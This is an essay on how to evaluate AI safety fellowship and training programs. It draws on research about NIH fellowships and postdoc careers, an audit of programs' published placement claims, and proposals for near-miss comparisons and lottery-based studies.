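Matching doesn't solve this. In the 2018 paper, Heggeness and colleagues estimate that the fellowship helped recipients by 7.0 to 8.8 points, slightly more than the 6.3 to 8.2 points by which it would have helped applicants in general. But the highest figure in each range comes from matching that ignored review scores. Matching on scores also works poorly for the highest-scoring fellows, because few rejected applicants scored as well.

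The model built by Traag's team covers all applicants, but the team had to assume how closely citations reflect quality. Early funding raises a person's later citation rate under some assumptions and lowers it under others. The result about applying again is more reliable because, at almost all the funders, it held under every assumption the team tried.

Top applicants could plausibly gain either more or less from a fellowship than near misses do. An outstanding young scientist would probably be the first to get other money, so losing a fellowship might not hurt her much. But a postdoc paid from a mentor's grant often has to work on the mentor's project, while the F32 lets her work on her own. That freedom could matter most to the people with the best ideas.

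Wang and colleagues also looked at clear winners, who had scored further above the line and had much better records than the near misses. Over the next ten years, the near misses who stayed in science did about as well as the clear winners. This doesn't show that the clear winners gained little from their grants, because reviewers may have favoured people who had just had an unusually good few years, and the comparison left out the near misses who had left science.

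Some funders now choose between borderline applications by lottery, but the strongest applicants never enter the draw.

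## Postdoctoral positions

The NIH fellowship studies mostly compare postdocs with each other, so they can't show whether a young scientist gains from taking a postdoc. Like a long fellowship, a postdoc is a temporary, mentored research job that is supposed to lead to a permanent one.

### From a short bridge to a long wait

Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, trace American postdocs back to 1876, when Johns Hopkins University gave four of its first 20 fellowships to men who already had doctorates. Numbers stayed fairly small until after the Second World War, when federal science funding grew. By 1967 universities employed about 16,000 postdocs, and a National Research Council report soon afterwards called the experience "for the most part an enjoyable one". The council titled its 1981 report *Postdoctoral Appointments and Disappointments*.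 Faculty jobs had become harder to get, and almost 40% of people who earned chemistry or physics doctorates in 1972 said they had extended a postdoc because they couldn't find other work.

The number of postdocs at US universities rose from about 18,000 in 1979 to 68,500 in 2019, though better counting explains some of the increase. The number of graduate students only doubled, and the number of full-time science and engineering faculty grew by 88% between 1977 and 2017.

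Ginther and Rosenbloom write that people also spend longer as postdocs than they used to, but an earlier study by Kahn and Ginther, *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* (2017), found no such trend among biomedical scientists with US doctorates. Throughout the period from 1980 to 2010, about 80% of graduates started in a postdoc, and they spent 4.5 of their first eight years in one. Career outcomes after the postdoc changed more. Ten years after the doctorate, 27% of former postdocs in the whole sample had a tenured or tenure-track research job, meaning a permanent professorship or a post that can become one. Among those who graduated between 2001 and 2003, only 21% did.

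Postdoc funding helps explain why so many people wait for so few faculty jobs. In 2023, research grants paid for 62% of postdocs, while fellowships and training grants paid for 14%. A professor with a grant can hire as many postdocs as it will cover, whether or not faculty jobs will exist for them later. When the NIH doubled its budget around the turn of the century, laboratories hired more postdocs and universities took on more doctoral students. Many of those students graduated just as the growth in funding ended, and became postdocs.

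This arrangement benefits the laboratories. Diethorn and Marschke (2023) report in *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* that between 1995 and 2013, biomedical postdocs worked about 10% more hours than industry scientists of the same age and degree, for half the salary. Ginther and Rosenbloom also find that biomedical departments publish more per professor in years when they have more postdocs. Postdocs accept these conditions because about 90% of new tenure-track research faculty in biomedicine have been postdocs, so skipping the postdoc usually means giving up on a faculty job. Diethorn and Marschke compare a postdoc to a lottery ticket. Taking a position can be sensible for each person, even though every additional postdoc lowers the others' chances of a faculty job.

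Ginther and Rosenbloom suggested in 2025 that the United States might have reached "peak postdoc" in 2019. But *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) puts the number of postdocs in 2024 at 69,877, the highest ever. Ginther and Rosenbloom may still turn out to be right, because that count came before the funding cuts of 2025. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs in March 2025 (*Before the Exodus?*, 2026). Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Only about 8% of the people contacted replied, and not everyone who plans to leave will go.

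### What former postdocs earn

Kahn and Ginther compared the salaries of biomedical scientists who started in a postdoc with those of scientists who went straight into other jobs. During the first four years, the median salary was $44,724 for the postdoc group and $73,662 for the others. Ten years after the doctorate, former postdocs were still earning about $12,000 a year less, after adjusting for field, background and signs of academic ability. Over 15 years, former postdocs who ended up in industry had earned about $240,000 less in present value, or 21%.

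Diethorn and Marschke used much of the same survey data but looked only at salaries after the postdoc ended. They found that former postdocs earned about 12% less on average and 16% less in industry. In a 2021 draft of *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties*, they also tried counting the postdoc as schooling instead of work experience. The industry penalty was then no longer statistically significant, and former postdocs in academia earned about 10% more than colleagues who had skipped a postdoc.

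An invented example shows how the same careers can produce both results. Anna and Ben finish their doctorates on the same day. Anna joins a company at $100,000 and gets a $4,000 raise every year. Ben spends five years as a postdoc at $50,000, then joins the same company with the same starting salary and raises. Ten years after their doctorates, Anna earns $140,000 and Ben earns $120,000.

If postdoc years count as experience, both have ten years of it, and Ben's penalty is $20,000, or 14%. If they count as schooling, Ben has only five years of experience. The right comparison is then with Anna when she had been working for five years, and she was earning $120,000 too, so the penalty is zero. For a postdoc of k years and a raise of r for each year of experience:

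penalty with postdoc as experience = penalty with postdoc as schooling + k × r

Here that is 0 + 5 × $4,000. Someone deciding whether to take a postdoc needs the first number, because she will be ten years older either way. She also needs to count the $290,000 that Ben gave up during the postdoc, when he earned $250,000 and Anna earned $540,000. The second number shows whether employers pay a former postdoc more than a new graduate. Zero is a poor result there, since people normally expect five more years of education to raise their starting salary.

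*What's Another Year?* (Cheng, 2021) covers science and engineering more broadly and estimates that each year as a postdoc lowers average annual earnings over a 30-year career by about $3,700, or roughly $112,000 in total.

Diethorn and Marschke think the industry penalty comes from learning the wrong skills. About three-quarters of postdocs mainly do basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry do. The others mostly manage people and projects, develop products or do applied research, which colleagues who hadn't done a postdoc had been practising since graduation. In the 2021 draft, adjusting for the tasks people had done in earlier jobs removed 65% of the industry penalty. Former postdocs in academic research jobs off the tenure track, where the work did match their training, earned 16% more than colleagues without a postdoc.

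### Who chooses a postdoc

Nobody assigned these scientists to postdocs at random, so the pay gap isn't purely an effect of the postdoc. The gap could be smaller or larger than the actual effect.

The estimated earnings loss from doing a postdoc would be too small if postdocs are more able to begin with. Kahn and Ginther found that people from higher-ranked departments and people who finished their doctorates faster were more likely to do a postdoc. Such people would presumably have earned more than average if they had gone straight into industry.

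The estimated industry penalty would be too big if people who do postdocs care less about money. A scientist who loves research may turn down management jobs, and would have earned less than her classmates with or without a postdoc. Cheng thinks the appeal of academic research probably explains the growth in postdocs better than investment in skills does. If she is right, people knowingly give up some of the lost income to do work they enjoy. Diethorn and Marschke tested part of this idea by adjusting for the tasks people do in their current jobs, and found no sign that differences in tasks explained the industry penalty. But two people with similar tasks can still differ in how hard they bargain or which company they choose.

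People who skip a postdoc may also have different talents. In fields where four in five graduates take one, those who don't may be unusually good at business or have had an unusually good offer. Kahn and Ginther rejected this explanation. They argued that if postdocs were the better academic researchers, they should earn more than non-postdocs in academic research jobs off the tenure track, but they earned less. However, that comparison included the low-paid postdoc years. When Diethorn and Marschke left those years out, they found the 16% premium, so Kahn and Ginther's argument no longer works.

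Much of the financial cost of a postdoc is certain, because postdocs earn much less during the position. Those who move to industry probably also earn less afterwards, since a mismatch in skills explains that penalty well, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Highly cited papers and staying in academia

*Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a study published in 2025, examines what distinguishes postdocs who become faculty. The researchers combined publication records with career histories from LinkedIn, according to Physics World's *The secret to academic success?*, and obtained a sample of 45,572 careers worldwide. In this sample, 41% of postdocs left academia.

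That looks encouraging next to the 79% of recent biomedical postdocs who had no tenure-track research job after ten years. But Duan and colleagues included only people who had gone on to a faculty job or left academia, excluding anyone still waiting. Other counts are much bleaker. *Breaking the glass door in academia?* reports that 86% of some 60,000 Italian postdocs had not become assistant professors, including those who went abroad or were still postdocs when the data ended. In *From pipeline to network*, Weber (2025) cites a figure of about 1% for the share of postdocs who hold a Swiss professorship four years after their doctorate, which is too early for most to have one. As with bootcamps, the rate depends heavily on whom you count and when.

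Duan and colleagues then compared postdocs who had written a "hit" paper with those who hadn't. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field in some year before the author's first faculty job. Youyou and Feng (2025) report in *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* that fewer than 60% of those without a hit during the postdoc became faculty, compared with more than 65% of those with one. A hit during the doctorate seemed to matter less. People who published less as postdocs than they had as students were also more likely to leave academia.

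Youyou and Feng write that a hit paper "boosts" the chance of a faculty job, but their data only show a correlation. Suppose 600 of 1,000 postdocs are determined to stay in academia and 400 are half-hearted. Suppose also that hits have no effect on careers, so 80% of the determined postdocs and 30% of the others stay whether or not they write one. Finally, suppose 20% of the determined postdocs write a hit, compared with 12% of the others, because people who plan to leave put less effort into their papers. Then 66% of the 168 people with a hit will stay, compared with 59% of the 832 without one. Differences in determination alone can therefore reproduce the whole gap. A skilled supervisor or a well-equipped laboratory could also produce it, by helping postdocs both to write good papers and to meet people who are hiring.

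A hit paper probably helps an applicant, since hiring committees read publication lists. But much of that benefit may come from displacing other applicants, because better papers don't increase the number of posts universities have to fill.

Duan and colleagues also found that people who had moderately changed their topic for the postdoc did better as young faculty than those who hadn't changed it. This comparison leaves out everyone who changed topic, failed and left, so it is poor evidence that changing topic is a good choice.

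### A bridge or a holding pattern

A postdoc is a bridge if most people who take one soon get the kind of job it prepares them for, and a holding pattern if they take it mainly to remain candidates for such jobs. The same distinction applies to people who take several safety fellowships in a row.

The number of permanent jobs per trainee matters most. A professor who always employs two postdocs, for 4.5 years each, will train about 13 of them in a 30-year career. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of the 13 can replace her. Better mentoring can't change that, although it might change which one succeeds. In biomedicine, the number of tenure-track research jobs grew by about 150% between 1981 and 2013, but the number of people with US doctorates grew by 278%.

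Time limits can stop people from waiting indefinitely. In 1998 the Association of American Universities recommended a six-year limit on total time as a postdoc, and 70% of its members had adopted one by 2005. Kahn and Ginther think this may have helped to shorten postdocs. A limit on each position does less, because people can take another one. *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017) covers 162 mathematicians leaving research postdocs that were meant to be non-renewable. A quarter got tenure-track jobs in departments that grant doctorates, and 22% went on to another postdoc, which would count as a success if every research job did.

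Limits also work better if people have somewhere else to go. Kahn and Ginther suggest that universities hire more permanent staff scientists, who would do much of the same work for better pay. Transferable skills would also help. In the invented example, if Ben had learned skills that earned him a starting salary of $120,000, he would have matched Anna's salary on his first day, though she would still have earned more in total.

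Many people don't know the odds, so they can't judge whether the wait is worthwhile. Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj (2022) surveyed 1,330 chemistry doctoral students at leading US departments for *Chasing the academic dream*. On average, the students put their chance of a tenure-track job at a research-intensive American university at 24%, but the historical rate was about 5%, according to UMass Amherst, where Ganguli works. Universities had done little to correct them. An earlier draft, *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2021), reports no placement information on the websites of 70% of the departments checked.

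The researchers sent a randomly chosen group of the students a link to placement records by department. A year later, these students rated their own chances about 3.8 percentage points lower than the others did, but they were just as likely to become postdocs.

Honest information may still be useful. After the 3.8-point drop from 24%, students still expected about four times the historical rate, so the trial doesn't show what they would do if they believed the true figure. They had also put years into a doctorate, and some wanted a postdoc for the research itself or for a visa. The information might change more decisions if people got it before starting a doctorate, which Ganguli and her co-authors suggest testing next.

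## What AI safety fellowships measure, and how they could be tested

Most chemistry departments didn't tell students where earlier graduates had ended up. Safety fellowships do publish placement rates, but rarely with enough detail for anyone to judge them. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited what 17 programs had published about their results, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows program. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or other non-participants. The programs that discussed what would have happened without the program had asked their own participants about it.

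Only two of the 17 programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its outcome measures before a cohort started. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advertised that 25% of its graduates found impactful roles within six months, but didn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research program, cited a 90% placement rate in recruitment posts. Talos, a European policy fellowship, cited a figure of 70% in a donation appeal and gave the numbers behind it, 58 of 83 people.

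The auditor checked each figure against the live page but used AI to search, and could have missed a report that was hard to find. Still, when Ryan Kidd of MATS replied, he offered survey results but no comparison group. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing its findings, so outsiders can't tell how it accounted for what participants would have done without MATS.

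The audit has had some effect. ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, responded by publishing an impact assessment that includes a response rate and a cost per outcome. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS is updating its own impact analysis. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), about a $13 million round of grants to career programs across many causes, reports that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes. The funder is considering shared standards, and one of its grants will pay to measure the long-term impact of the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in governments.

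### What alumni report

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on AI alignment, including 29% who did so independently. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

In the survey, about 78% also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which most people could write without a fellowship.

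Another 30% said they would have come without a stipend. The auditor took this as a sign that MATS selects people who would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but their willingness to come unpaid also suggests they expected to gain a lot from the program.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It treats the results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The figures need care even as an upper bound, because the results place 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organizations, while the accompanying text gives "50–80%+". The results also place all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced AI, and 94% of them at a safety organization. Some people could belong in both categories, but an overlap that large looks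 like a coding error.

Of the survey respondents, 32 said MATS had helped them gain research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The résumé and the reference are valuable at least partly as signals. But alumni probably can't separate these benefits reliably, just as participants in the US employment programs couldn't judge how much those programs had helped them. NextBillion describes a similar problem with an advisory service for farmers. They rated it well, but a randomized trial found that it hadn't increased their knowledge of good farming practices, which was its main purpose.

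Some programs have looked up participants' careers instead of relying on surveys. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin researched 101 participants and judged whether those who had become more active in the field would have done so without the camp. This avoids survey non-response, but the judgment about each person is still a guess. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, which discloses that the directors of the firm that did it were alumni. Still, AI Safety Camp was the only program in the audit to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full, and it had one of the smallest budgets.

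BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* compares how many students worked on AI safety before and after its course. Only 18 of the 342 people it accepted were in the field at the start. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the course's effect from other causes, such as a growing job market.

### Taking a second fellowship

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best public data on what fellows do next. Of the 647 people it covers, 72 (11%) went on to another fellowship. The rate was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge. These rates will probably rise, because the data include people who were still in their first fellowship.

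Some people may need six months of funding and mentoring, rather than three, to change careers. Others may take another fellowship because they can't find a job, like postdocs who extend their positions while they wait for a faculty post. The count doesn't separate these groups, so a program should report second fellowships separately from jobs. Otherwise, someone who is still looking for work counts as a success.

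The estimate that about 80% of alumni stayed in the field is also rough. It is based on one person's judgment of each case, without a formal definition of working in AI safety, and the sample was alumni who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

To find a fair comparison group, an evaluator needs to know how a program selects people. MATS (2026) gives unusual detail in an unsigned analysis of its internal admissions data, generated in May. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the applications and scored them against written criteria, and roughly 600 people advanced to the last stage, where they applied to individual research streams. Each stream was led by one or more mentors and ranked its applicants. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 people.

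These rankings seem noisy. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' later ratings of them. The analysis puts the figure at about 25% at most, although it was higher in one cohort. A timed coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

The figures probably understate how informative applications are. Mentors rated only the people they had accepted, who were all fairly strong, and those accepted despite a poor coding score usually had other strengths. A test can distinguish good applicants from bad ones among 2,200 applicants and still fail to rank the best 120.

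A near-miss study needs only the second kind of noise. One senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale and later rated them again. The ratings barely changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If fellowship scores contain independent errors of that size that follow a bell curve, the lower-scoring of two applicants half a point apart will be the more promising one about 40% of the time. For applicants three points apart, that falls to 6%. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be very similar, even if the scores separate stronger from weaker applicants well overall.

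However, MATS has no single admissions cutoff. Interpretability streams, which study the inner workings of AI models, give more weight to mathematics, while streams on controlling AI systems give more weight to software engineering. Two applicants with the same overall score can therefore have very different chances. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, applicants can also add streams at the final stage, so one person may appear on several lists, and someone whom one mentor rejects may become another mentor's fellow.

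Mentors also learn things that the scores leave out. If a mentor chooses between two equally scored applicants because one did better on a work test, the test result may also predict the applicants' careers. The low variance figures describe only written applications, so they don't show that mentors' final decisions are close to random.

The only fairly sharp cutoff in the selection process is the score needed to reach the final stage. Streams almost never ranked anyone from the bottom tenth of those who advanced, so crossing the cutoff barely changed an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. A regression discontinuity there would therefore be of little use.

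### Comparing past fellows with near misses

A program can run its first study using old records, without changing anyone's chance of admission. With separate streams, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator publishes the outcome, the date for measuring it and the method of analysis before seeing any results.
2. For each stream in a past cohort, she finds out how many places it had before the mentor ranked anyone. If it had two, she compares the people ranked first and second with those ranked third and fourth.
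3. An assistant collects everyone's job history and publications, removing names and every mention of the fellowship.
4. Two people who don't know who attended classify each career separately, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The evaluator compares the two groups within each stream, averages the differences, and publishes the result whatever it is.

The evaluator has to keep people in their original groups. If a third-ranked applicant later gets in because somebody declines, moving him to the fellows' group would bring back the selection bias. She can correct for such cases as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

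The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, with publications as a second. The first measure should put second fellowships, jobs at the program itself and work on making AI more capable into separate categories. The publication count should exclude papers written during the fellowship, because including them would credit the program just for keeping fellows occupied. The summer 2026 cohort won't reach the 18-month mark until late 2027, so a study that starts now would have to use earlier cohorts, in which streams reviewed applications separately and may have kept less consistent records.

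Public profiles can also bias the comparison, because fellows may update LinkedIn more often than rejected applicants do. The evaluator shouldn't assume that anyone she can't find has left the field. She could pay people in both groups to answer a short survey and check whether their answers match their profiles.

Ratings of research would give faster results. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to assess 56 scholars, and the mentors thought 77% could be lead author of a paper at a top conference. But nobody rates the people who weren't admitted, and MATS later found that mentors' separate ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. A fairer test would be to pay fellows and narrowly rejected applicants to complete the same research task, and have outside experts grade it blind.

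Programs also need permission to use applicants' data, because applicants supplied it for an admissions decision, not for a study of their careers. The auditor proposed either asking past applicants for fresh consent or documenting a legal basis for using the data without it, and hiding people's identities during the analysis in both cases. Asking people for consent after rejecting them could also bias the results, because those whose careers are going well may be more likely to agree. Programs could ask future applicants on the application form, before anyone knows who will get in.

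### How many people a study needs

The table shows the smallest gap that each comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that about 70% of fellows and 60% of non-fellows enter the field.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a summer 2026 offer against the waiting list | 120 and 63 | 21 points |
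| The 60 lowest-ranked people with offers against the waiting list | 60 and 63 | 24 points |
| Several cohorts or programs combined | 350 and 350 | 10 points |
| The same, as a regression discontinuity | 1,400 and 1,400 | 10 points |

The first comparison is the most precise that MATS could make with one cohort and its waiting list, but it includes top applicants, who would probably do better even without the fellowship. The second is fairer but less precise. Either study would probably miss a 10-point effect, even though an effect that size would be valuable. A statistically insignificant result from one cohort therefore doesn't show that a fellowship doesn't work.

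A regression discontinuity needs about four times as many people as a simple comparison of averages if scores are evenly spread and the evaluator fits a separate straight line on each side of the cutoff. The evaluator has to estimate where each line meets the cutoff, at the edge of the data, so errors in the slopes strongly affect the result. Safety fellowships would probably do better to compare the averages of applicants who were narrowly admitted and narrowly rejected, and accept a small remaining bias.

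### Combining programs

Most programs are smaller than MATS. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, which teaches technical skills for safety research, takes about 30. But if ten programs each contributed the last 12 people they admitted and the first 12 they rejected from each of three cohorts, the combined sample would have 360 admitted and 360 rejected applicants.

The programs would first need to agree on which outcome to measure. They wouldn't need to score applicants in the same way, because each fellow would be compared with applicants to the same program and cohort. Reviewers within a program would need to be reasonably consistent, which staff could check by having two people score the same application without seeing each other's marks.

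Many people apply to several fellowships, so a shared study would have to link their records. Suppose attending a fellowship has a 10-point effect compared with attending none, but 30% of the near misses attend an equally good one elsewhere. The expected gap falls to 7 points, and detecting it takes about 700 people in each group.

An average across programs may not describe any of them. A one-week course and a six-month research placement could have very different effects, so it would make sense to start by combining programs of similar length and purpose. Some programs also accept most of their applicants, which leaves few narrowly rejected applicants. BlueDot's 2022 course, for example, accepted 76% of its 450 applications.

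### A lottery that mentors could accept

Mentors may have seen something in the people they chose that past records can't account for. A lottery can remove this worry without forcing fellows on any mentor. Each mentor would first take the applicants she clearly prefers, much as the science summer programs guaranteed places to their highest-ranked finalists. For her last place, she would name two people she would be equally happy to supervise, and a computer would choose one at random. A mentor without such a pair would stay out of the draw.

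If a mentor is indifferent between two applicants, choosing one by lottery leaves her no worse off. With 40 mentors per cohort, data from one cohort would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 30 points or more, and detecting a 10-point gap would take nine cohorts. Several programs running the same kind of lottery could collect that much data sooner. The program should tell applicants about the lottery before they apply, and the evaluator should follow both applicants in every pair.

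One reader of the audit suggested giving lottery losers a certificate showing that they had qualified. This would lessen their disappointment and also change what the lottery measures. Winners and losers could both show employers that they had passed selection, so the remaining gap in outcomes would come mostly from what the fellowship provides, such as training, contacts and a mentor's reference. A program could give the certificate to a random half of the losers to measure how much proof of selection helps by itself.

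### The case against testing

Kidd's main objection is that MATS depends on its mentors. They volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he thinks good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. If a lottery gave a top mentor a slightly worse fellow, it would waste the mentor's time, which is the program's scarcest resource. This is a strong argument against drawing all 120 names at random, but a much weaker one against letting a mentor break a tie by lottery. It doesn't apply to a study of past applicants.

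Kidd also expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, and MATS's most important results, such as new research organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear. A lottery that needs nine cohorts could well finish too late to be useful. But the results of the early cohorts already exist, and somebody could collect them in a few months.

He asked what anyone would do differently with the answer, and that seems to be the real disagreement. The study isn't worth doing if staff would run the same program, and funders would pay for it, whatever the result. But funders have other options, including research grants and salaries. Kairos, which runs several of the audited programs, recently raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. A careful study would probably cost a tiny fraction of that.

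A harder problem, raised by a member of ML4Good's team, is that comparisons near the cutoff leave out the strongest participants. ML4Good expects the best three people in a group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another reader of the audit raised a similar worry, the auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a program may make more difference to people near the cutoff. Kidd argues that people with a better option would choose it over MATS. That suggests participants find MATS attractive, but not that they would have left the field without it, and nobody has data that would settle the question.

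A program could admit all of its strongest applicants, randomly choose which ones start six months later, and see what that group does without the fellowship in the meantime. People in that group might put off looking for a job because they already have a place, which would make the program look more effective than it is. Kidd would also have good reason to object to the delay.

He says that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers faster, including people who might have got there anyway. That makes the study easier, because a faster start can be measured sooner than a lasting change of career. An evaluator could compare the shares of fellows and near misses working in the field after 6, 12, 24 and 36 months. If fellows are ahead at first and the near misses catch up after two years, the program mostly saved time. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had sped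 up a publication by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months, but those answers don't show whether alumni found jobs sooner.

Kidd also doubts that outside evaluators know enough about AI safety to judge impact, since experts disagree about which research makes AI safer. A study of careers can show whether a fellowship leads more people to work on AI safety, but not whether their work makes AI safer. A funder who thinks the work is useless shouldn't pay for the fellowship, even if more people do the work as a result.

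### Who would have had the job otherwise

None of these studies would measure displacement, which critics have reason to worry about. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that most programs train researchers even though the field has a greater shortage of other people, such as those who can run organizations. Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* points out that an organization with 300 to 500 applicants for a job may turn away many who are about as capable as the person it hires.

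A field can have many applicants but few good ones. Some people who work with safety organizations say employers still compete fiercely for a small group who can do the hardest work. The field could have too many beginners and too few experienced researchers.

Whenever an organization hires a fellow, an evaluator could ask the hiring manager who else was in the final group and what would have happened if the fellow hadn't applied. The manager might have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. Asking immediately matters because, after a year of working with someone, a manager may find it hard to imagine having hired anyone else. The evaluator could check the answers against records of how long posts stay open and how often organizations advertise them again.

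Suppose a lottery shows that ten more of a fellowship's 100 fellows get safety jobs than would have got them without it, and employers say that 30% of the posts would otherwise have stayed empty. If those ten posts are typical and the displaced candidates leave the field, the program added about three people. It may also have improved the work in the other seven posts, if the fellows are better than the people they displaced. The evaluator could ask managers how well the runner-up would have done, though most managers will want to believe they chose well.

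80,000 Hours, a careers organization, has come closest to collecting such evidence. It reports 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering, though the employer might have found someone equally good anyway.

The same interviews could also measure how much hiring time a fellowship saves, a benefit that readers of the audit raised. A fellowship that only identifies good people may save employers weeks of screening, even if every fellow would have found a safety job anyway. Managers could estimate how many hours they would have spent finding the same person. If a fellowship saved 40 employers 50 hours each, the total would be 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year.
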